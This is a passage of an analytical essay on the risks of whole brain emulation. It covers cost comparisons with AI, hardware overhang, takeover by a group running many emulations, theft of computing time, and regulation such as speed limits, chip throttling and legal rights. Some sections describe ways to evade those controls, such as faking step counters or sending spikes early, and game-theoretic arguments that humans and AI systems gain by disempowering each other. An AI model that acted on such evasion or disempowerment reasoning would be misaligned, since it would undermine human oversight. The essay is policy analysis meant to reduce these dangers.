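Such AI would also be far cheaper to run. The roughly 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, by the memo's estimate. Writing a 2,000-word document costs a few cents with AI and would cost tens of thousands of dollars or more with an emulation. Distillation, if it worked, would narrow the gap, but a distilled person would keep the habits and limits of a human mind, while AI developers can drop any that get in the way.

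### What remains of the upload monopoly

In Shulman's scenario, one project has millions of fast researchers while its rivals have only humans. Suppose instead that everyone already has capable AI when a project gets the first emulation. If the project controls 1% of the AI chips expected by the end of 2026, or about 400,000, it can run 20 emulations. At five times human speed, they do the work of about 100 people. A rival with the same number of chips can run 25,000 to 50,000 copies of an AI model. The emulations would give the project an advantage only if it took more than 250 copies of the AI to match one human researcher, in which case the AI would not be very capable.

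A monopoly on labour therefore looks unlikely. A dictator who didn't trust AI might still want copies of one trusted officer in the most sensitive posts, but the copies would only protect power the dictator already had.

AI could also revive the older scenario in a different form. If AI speeds up nanotechnology, nanofactories and extremely fast computers may exist before anyone finishes scanning a human brain. The first emulation might then run thousands of times faster than a person from the start. However, whoever owned the AI that developed those machines would probably already be far ahead and could run AI on the same computers, so the struggle for control may be over before emulations matter.

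The exception is a world that has stopped building stronger AI. If countries agreed to ban it and kept the ban for a decade or two, research on brains could catch up. An emulation project's rivals would then have no AI more capable than its emulations, as Shulman and Hanson originally imagined. The project might also be legal, if the people who wrote the ban had thought only about designed AI.

### Whether to try for emulation first

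Some people have wanted emulation to come first because they thought it would make AI safer. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who worked at an early AI safety organisation, argued that it could give researchers time. If one project were four years ahead of everyone else and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, its safety researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work out how to build AI with good aims before a rival could catch up. Schons says concern about AI also drew him to the subject, though he is now less sure emulation would help.

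At five times human speed, the same four-year lead gives 20 subjective years. Running 20 emulations for those four years would cost about $28 billion, enough for a government to pay 17,500 senior professionals over the same period. The emulations' only advantage would be that each could spend 20 subjective years thinking about one problem.

Salamon and Shulman also recognised that a world of emulations would be unstable. The emulations' owners could alter and copy them, and any owner might decide to build AI early. If emulation speeds up safety researchers and careless ones equally, the careless ones will still finish first, and sooner than they would have without it.

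Fast uploads could still favour safety if safety research involves less waiting for experiments and hardware. In the example below, developing dangerous AI takes five years of thinking and five of experiments and chip-building, while developing a method for making it safe takes fifteen years of thinking and one of experiments.

| | Human speed | Five times | A thousand times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI | 10 years | 6 years | 5 years |
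| A method for making it safe | 16 years | 4 years | 1 year |

At human speed, dangerous AI arrives six years before the safety method, but at five times human speed the safety method comes first. This was easier to believe when AI safety was mostly theory. Much of it now consists of training and testing large models, which takes computer time. If the safety method instead needed six years of thinking and ten of experiments, dangerous AI would come first at every speed.

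In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom added that developing emulation first would mean going through two dangerous changes instead of one, since AI would probably still follow. Suppose AI alone carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and an era of emulations carries a 10% risk of its own. The emulations would have to cut the risk from AI to about 11% just to keep the total risk at 20%. They might manage it if they were wise and had time. But someone who favours this route has to expect a large benefit from it, and needs some reason to think that emulation can still arrive before AI.

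### Partial emulations

Bostrom also worried that people aiming to emulate a whole brain might end up with a partial emulation. Long before anyone can copy a whole person, researchers may understand how some part of the brain learns or plans, and AI developers could build that part into their own systems. The resulting systems would have some of a human's abilities and possibly none of the feelings that make people care about each other. Safety researchers would lose the benefit of starting from a decent person, and would have less time to prepare.

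Brain research has influenced AI design before. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 "neocognitron", an ancestor of modern image-recognition networks, on what biologists had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Some organisations now mapping brains also hope to improve AI. E11 Bio (2024) lists "more human-like AI" among the reasons for mapping large brains, and the Allen Institute says emulation may help AI learn more efficiently.

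Brain data may also be used more directly, to train AI models. Stanford University plans to record about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The scans measure blood flow and magnetic fields, so they don't show individual synapses. A model trained on them could predict how a brain responds without being an emulation of anyone.

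The partial-emulation argument is much weaker than it was in 2014, because AI has become very capable with little recent help from neuroscience. The memo estimates that another $100 million spent on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. But that average may include a small chance of a much larger effect. People can learn a new job from a few weeks of experience, while AI models still need far more examples to learn many skills. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days may partly explain this difference. Emulation researchers have to discover those rules before they can build an emulation that learns as a person does, and an AI company could use them as soon as they were published.

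## Conditions and rules that would make the danger smaller

A group that can run thousands of cheap emulations as soon as the first one works might be able to take over the world, but a group with one slow, expensive emulation could not. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which researchers overcome the obstacles to emulation, and they thought it was closely tied to computer security. Governments can influence both that order and computer security, and could add rules about chips, copies and legal rights.

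### The last obstacle

An emulation needs a scan, a set of rules for how neurons behave, and enough computing power. If computing power comes last, the first project can barely afford to run one emulation. If the scan or the rules come last, chips may already be cheap enough for the project to run many emulations at once, which is the hardware overhang that worried Hanson.

Suppose two projects build the same emulation, which needs the computing power of 20,000 H100s and runs at five times human speed. Each project spends $350 million a year on computing. The first finishes at today's prices, and the second finishes when the same money buys a thousand times as much computing.

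| | Today's prices | A thousandfold overhang |
|---|---|---|
| Emulations at the start | 1 | 1,000 |
| Equivalent number of human researchers | 5 | 5,000 |
| Cost of an hour of thought | $8,000 | $8 |
| First doubling of research in Shulman's model (α = 1) | 1,400 years | 1.4 years |

The last row assumes that 10,000 researcher-years of work came before the first emulation. At today's prices, human researchers would still do nearly all further research. With the overhang, emulated thought would cost a twenty-fifth of what a senior professional charges. If the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every year, a project that started at today's prices would need ten years to reach the point where a project with the overhang starts. Other governments could use those ten years to respond.

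The overhang would also let far more groups run emulations, since each would cost only $350,000 a year to run. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) raises this concern about AI, and its worst case is a world where anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Having many owners would make it harder for one group to dominate, but it would also make an attack with replicators or other weapons more likely, because a single reckless owner could be enough to cause one.

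Sandberg and Shulman had already made the overhang argument about designed AI in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). They suggested that AI might depend on rare insights that extra researchers could do little to hurry, while chips kept improving. AI would then arrive late and have sudden effects. Sandberg thought it might be safer to hurry emulation instead, because money can speed up scanning. He added that slow progress in neuroscience could delay emulation and create the same overhang.

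### Sandberg's estimate of the order

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated how likely each order was. His program generated 100,000 possible futures and chose the following at random for each:

- The amount of detail an emulation needs, centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons.
- The project's budget for computing, between $1 million and $1 billion.
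- The future price of computing, based on past prices and eventually levelling off.
- The year when serious work on scanning starts, within 30 years, and how long it takes, typically about ten years.
- The time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a working model, which varies much more.

Emulation arrives in each future when the last of the three requirements is ready. Among the futures where it arrived, the median date was 2064, half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% fell before 2040. In a fifth of the futures, computers never became good enough.

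Computing power came last in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These shares depend heavily on the price data. With an older set of prices, neuroscience came last in 51% of cases and computing in 32%. When Sandberg assumed that computing would improve at a steady exponential rate, which was slower, the median date moved to 2115 and computing usually came last.

Sandberg measured the overhang by how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first one arrived. If computing was the last requirement to be met, the number was at most one. Otherwise it was most often below 1,000, but in the most extreme quarter of cases it reached several billion. Those cases combine a late breakthrough with an unexpectedly simple brain, and he was unsure how seriously to take them. The thousandfold overhang in the example above is small by this measure. If 20,000 H100s now cost about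 $500 million, a million dollars would buy enough computing for two emulations with that overhang.

Sandberg wrote that the model mostly combines his own guesses, but its structure still helps in interpreting what has happened since. A price of $500 million is already within his budget range, while scanning and neuroscience are probably decades from ready. So if the recent hardware estimates are right, computing will not come last. When the cases where computing comes last are removed from his main results, neuroscience comes last in about 81% of the rest.

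There is least warning when neuroscience is the last piece to be ready. Sandberg expected that a breakthrough could then come suddenly, after most people had stopped paying attention. When computing is last, emulations of small animals show that the method works long before anybody can afford to emulate a human. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* is more optimistic, because researchers will very probably emulate a simple worm before a human. A worm emulation would give some warning in either case, but if enough chips already exist, the later steps could follow quickly.

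Computing could still be the last obstacle if emulation needs molecular detail, or scanning could be if AI solves the neuroscience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points towards scanning, which it treats as a large physical job however much scientists know.

### Scanning people before anyone can run them

Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it might be safer to scan brains before scientists fully understood them, though they were less sure of this and said it depended more on the scenario. If scanning comes first, scans of different people can accumulate while neuroscientists work out how brains function, and all those people can then start running at about the same time. If scanning comes last, the project has only one scan on the day emulation becomes possible, and every early emulation may be a copy of that person.

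A population of emulations made from many different people would be harder to use for a takeover. Unlike copies of one person, they would react differently to the same argument or bribe, and some might report a plot. Employers could also choose among them, so no single line of copies would control the labour market.

Scanning a variety of people would offer much protection only if the scans belonged to many different institutions or to the people's families. A government that owned a thousand scans could run only the most loyal person's scan and leave the rest in storage.

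Cost is another problem because it limits how many people can be scanned. A project that bought the 16,000 microscopes needed to scan one brain in a year would have scanned only ten people after a decade, which is better than one but still a small population to rely on.

Scanning first may also produce fewer results that AI developers could use. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that they could use partial results from emulation research. Its author thinks research on the brain's wiring alone might be an exception, because it doesn't try to work out how the brain learns, but holds this view only weakly, since any research that leads to full emulations should also produce powerful partial ones along the way.

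### Whether owners can protect their computing time

An emulation needs a computer to run. As long as owners control their computers, they can refuse to run a dangerous emulation, and one that wants to copy itself has to pay for the computing time. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could enforce their property rights in computing time. They expected it to be more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing time were easy to steal, in which case whoever stole the most could have the largest workforce.

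Present hardware makes this kind of theft difficult. An emulation needs tens of thousands of chips with very fast links between them, so a thief could not run one on hacked home computers. A message across the internet might take 50 milliseconds, and a simulation that waited for one after every 0.1-millisecond step would run 500 times slower than a person. The thief would have to take over a large data centre, and the owner would soon notice the loss of 20,000 chips that earn about $40,000 an hour.

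An overhang would remove much of this protection. If chips became a thousand times more powerful, the same emulation would fit on 20 of them, and a thief could hide it in almost any data centre. Good security therefore matters more the later emulation arrives.

Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. Eckersley and Sandberg reasoned as follows:

- If owners can keep their computers secure, publishing makes emulation safer. Many groups can then build emulations, and none of them gets a monopoly.
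- If computers are bound to be insecure, publishing may make it more dangerous. Anyone who steals computing time will already have the software to use it.

They thought the first case might be true and tentatively recommended open research and free software. Secrecy has a weakness in the second case too, because a project with insecure computers can't keep its secrets. A skilled foreign intelligence agency might steal the emulation even if the method were never published. Secrecy would mainly keep it from less skilled thieves, who are more numerous.

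A year later, Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015) that computers would have to be rebuilt from the ground up to be truly secure. Attackers can learn secrets from how long a chip takes to do something, how much power it uses or what radio signals it gives off. Computers also contain many smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody has thoroughly redesigned them to resist modern attacks.

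He also described a dilemma about using the same system everywhere. A single well-funded system can be very hard to break into, but anyone who succeeds can break into every copy. If all emulations ran on the same program, one flaw might let an attacker change the loyalties of millions of emulated workers at once, even if those workers were copied from many different people.

The experience of 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle which case is true. AI has made attacks faster and cheaper, and has let less skilled people attempt them. It has also helped defenders find and fix flaws, and ordinary precautions still stop most attacks. The owner of a large, well-run data centre can probably protect its computing time from criminals, but protecting it from a determined government is much harder. Computer security does nothing to protect outsiders from the owner. This supports publishing basic research on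 scanning and neurons more strongly than it supports publishing a finished emulation that anyone could run.

### Rules on speed, copies and large computers

Governments could also regulate emulations directly. The main options differ a good deal in who could enforce them.

| Rule | Who could enforce it | How evasion might show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on speed or copying | National regulators and data-centre operators | More work than the declared emulations could do | Dearer emulated labour |
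| Licences for large clusters | National governments | Unexplained electricity use or missing chips | Delay and inspections for other users |
| Control of chip production | States that host chip factories or supply them | Large buildings that use a lot of power and water | Slower progress in everything that uses chips |
| Legal standing for emulations | Courts | Emulations that nobody outside can contact | Owners lose control of their workers |
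| Shared access among states | A treaty organisation | Large purchases outside the shared project | Every member gets the technology |

A speed limit would be easy to write, but an owner might need to change only one setting to break it. Inspectors could check the simulation's step counter. An emulation running at human speed takes 864 million steps of 0.1 milliseconds in a day, so one that took four billion in a day must have run at nearly five times human speed. An owner could fake the counter, which is a reason to build the limit into the chips.

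*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes chips that can slow selected kinds of work by varying amounts, whereas shutting down the whole chip also stops harmless work. To limit emulations, a chip could delay the messages it sends to other chips. A 50-microsecond delay would limit an emulation to about twice human speed if it exchanged spikes after every step. Software that sent spikes early could avoid some of the delay, and a distilled emulation small enough to run on one chip would avoid all of it.

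Limiting emulations to human speed would raise the cost of an hour of thought from $8,000 to $40,000 at today's prices, but it would not obviously wrong the emulations. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* raises the question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. A limit at human speed would be compatible with such a right, but a much lower limit would make it hard for an emulation to talk to friends and family outside.

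A regulator could limit copying by counting chips. Somebody with a licence for 20,000 chips can run only one emulation at a time, however many saved states are in storage. The chips alone in a cluster that size draw about 14 megawatts, which a power company would notice. But thousands of AI chips look much the same from outside whether they are running AI models or emulations. Inspectors would need to examine the traffic between chips, since a brain simulation sends huge numbers of very small messages.

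Microscopes may be easier to monitor than chips for now. Governments could require manufacturers to report large orders, since no ordinary laboratory needs thousands of advanced microscopes. The requirement would cost little and would reveal a project before it had an emulation. However, it would stop working once scanning needed much less equipment, and it could not stop somebody from stealing a finished brain scan.

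### Control of chip factories

In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern argues that governments could delay emulation by regulating the factories that make advanced chips, without arguing that they should. Emulation needs enormous computing power, which depends on steady improvements in chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. When Gwern wrote the essay, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips.

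This concentration seems likely to last because new factories cost so much. Gwern cites estimates of $20 billion or more for one advanced factory, comparable to the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. Splitting production among many small factories would make each chip much more expensive, which would itself slow progress.

The factories are also fragile. In 2010, a power interruption of less than a tenth of a second stopped a Toshiba memory factory in Japan. The factory took two days to return to full production, and the company's output for the quarter fell by 20%. Recovery from a bigger shock can take much longer. After floods hit hard-drive factories in Thailand in 2011, one large buyer waited two years for prices to return to their earlier level. Research had presumably continued in the meantime, but Gwern found no sign that prices caught up with their old trend.

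A government would find it hard to hide an advanced factory, which needs huge clean rooms, a lot of very pure water and as much as 60 megawatts of power. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison than illegal drug laboratories, which are small and use methods that are often a century old. Many people in the 1940s expected nuclear weapons to spread to most countries, but only a handful have them today, and those that developed them later mostly built fairly crude designs.

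Gwern also gives reasons to doubt that states would act. When the United States was the only nuclear power, it did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, although the case for doing so was much clearer than any case for attacking chip factories. China might refuse to join an agreement because it puts economic growth first and distrusts treaties designed by other countries. Anthony Berglas, who had earlier proposed a ban on faster computers, later concluded that restricting hardware would not work.

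Slowing chip progress would harm nearly everyone by holding back medicine, science and economic growth, and Gwern notes that poverty kills people too. If an emulation needs only 20,000 present-day chips, it is already too late to prevent the first one by slowing chip progress, but controlling chip production could still limit how many follow.

### Legal rights and shared projects

Emulations without legal protection have more reason to rebel. Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to argue similarly that, under present law, humans and AI systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by disempowering the other, regardless of what the other side does, even though both would be better off at peace.

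Some made-up payoffs show how rights could change this. Suppose each side gets 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, while an attack on a peaceful side gives the attacker 4 and the victim 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Now suppose contracts and property let the two sides trade, which adds 2 to each side's payoff if both stay peaceful. Peace is then worth 5 to each, so neither gains by attacking if the other stays peaceful. Each side might still attack out of fear that the other will.

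Salib and Goldstein recommend the basic private rights to make contracts, hold property and go to court, which companies already have. Courts could extend these rights to emulations without inventing much new law. An owner could evade the rule by cutting emulations off from everyone else, so inspectors would need to be able to speak to each one in private. The rights would also do little to restrain a group strong enough to ignore the courts.

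Voting is riskier because emulations can copy themselves. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss digital minds that might have much stronger claims to resources and influence than any human, partly because such minds can be mass-produced. If every copy had a vote, one person who doubled her numbers every month could have about 67 million votes after 26 months, given enough computers. A fixed vote for each original person would avoid this, though copies who had lived apart for years might reasonably object.

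Hanson argued in 1994 that people would do better to accept uploads than to delay or segregate them, and should at most tax them. A tax on uploads' labour could support people who had lost their wages, and it would give the tax authority a reason to find hidden copies. But a country with high taxes might lose its uploads to one with low taxes, since a program can move much more easily than a factory.

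States could also share a single emulation project. Each could supply some of the people to be scanned, and the computers could be designed to start a new copy only if several governments approved it. No member would then have to fear that another would succeed first. Once there were emulations to serve on the joint inspection teams described earlier, those teams could check the computers.

The main danger is that a member uses what it learned from the shared project to run a secret one. To make its first scan, the secret project would have to buy many microscopes. If it stole a scan from the shared project instead, it would need only chips, which would be much harder to trace. Sharing also gives the technology to every member, including any that later turns hostile. In a study cited by 80,000 Hours, Daniel Eth and colleagues (2013) treated the choice between cooperation and competition as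 one of the two most uncertain factors in how emulation would develop, and judged moderate cooperation the most likely outcome.

### Delay and the overhang

Governments that want more time could slow down brain research or chip development, but the two affect the overhang differently. If the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a ten-year ban on brain research would mean the first emulations arrive with 32 times as much computing available for the same money. A ten-year halt in chip progress would add nothing to the overhang.

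A ban on brain research is much easier to introduce, because it affects a few hundred specialists instead of the whole economy. But it could be worse than doing nothing if it ended suddenly or if one country broke it in secret. A government that bans brain research should therefore also plan for abundant computing, for example by preparing limits on the size of clusters emulations may use.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would generally be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This argument was stronger in 2014, because computing power was then more likely to be the last obstacle. It still holds in part, because if computing improves at the rate above, there would be an overhang of roughly a thousandfold or more compared with today by the late 2040s, Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

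Hurrying also has drawbacks. It could help AI developers, and it leaves less time to test whether emulations stay sane. Hanson's post *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* mentions that some people want to delay emulation so that society can think about it seriously, while others want projects to start early because they expect serious thought to begin only when there are visible projects. The history of nanotechnology guidelines gives some support to both sides, since a small group wrote rules early but governments showed little interest.

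Better computer security and reports of large microscope orders help whether emulation comes early or late, so the choice between hurrying and delaying it may be easier than it looks. Neither measure requires anyone to make that choice, and neither would need much international agreement to begin.

### What existing laws would cover

Lawmakers wrote the current rules on AI and chips with trained models in mind, so the rules would cover emulations unevenly. Export controls would probably apply most directly, because the United States restricts sales of advanced chips regardless of what the buyer plans to run on them. These controls would hinder an emulation project in a restricted country but not one in the United States. They classify chips mainly by how fast they do the arithmetic that AI needs, but an emulation depends more on memory and the links between chips. A project might therefore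 manage with chips below the limits.

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs. An emulation might well fit that definition. If so, a company that used one to screen job applicants would have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk uses.

The strictest rules for general-purpose models fit emulations less well. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and some American state laws on frontier AI use a similar test with a higher threshold. A faithful emulation comes from a scan, so it may have no training in the usual sense, but it learns while it runs. At 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would pass 10²⁵ operations in about six months, and a court might have to decide whether those operations counted as training. A distilled emulation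 would be a trained network, so these laws would apply to it more clearly.

Laws against hacking would apply to anyone who stole an emulation or the computing time to run it. They would protect the owner, while the emulation would legally be software. No AI or chip law limits how fast an emulation may run, how many copies an owner may make, or whether the owner may delete them.

The largest gap is in national security. The EU's Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as those developed only for scientific research. A secret government project could therefore fall completely outside the Act, and Shulman thought any successful private effort would become such a project.
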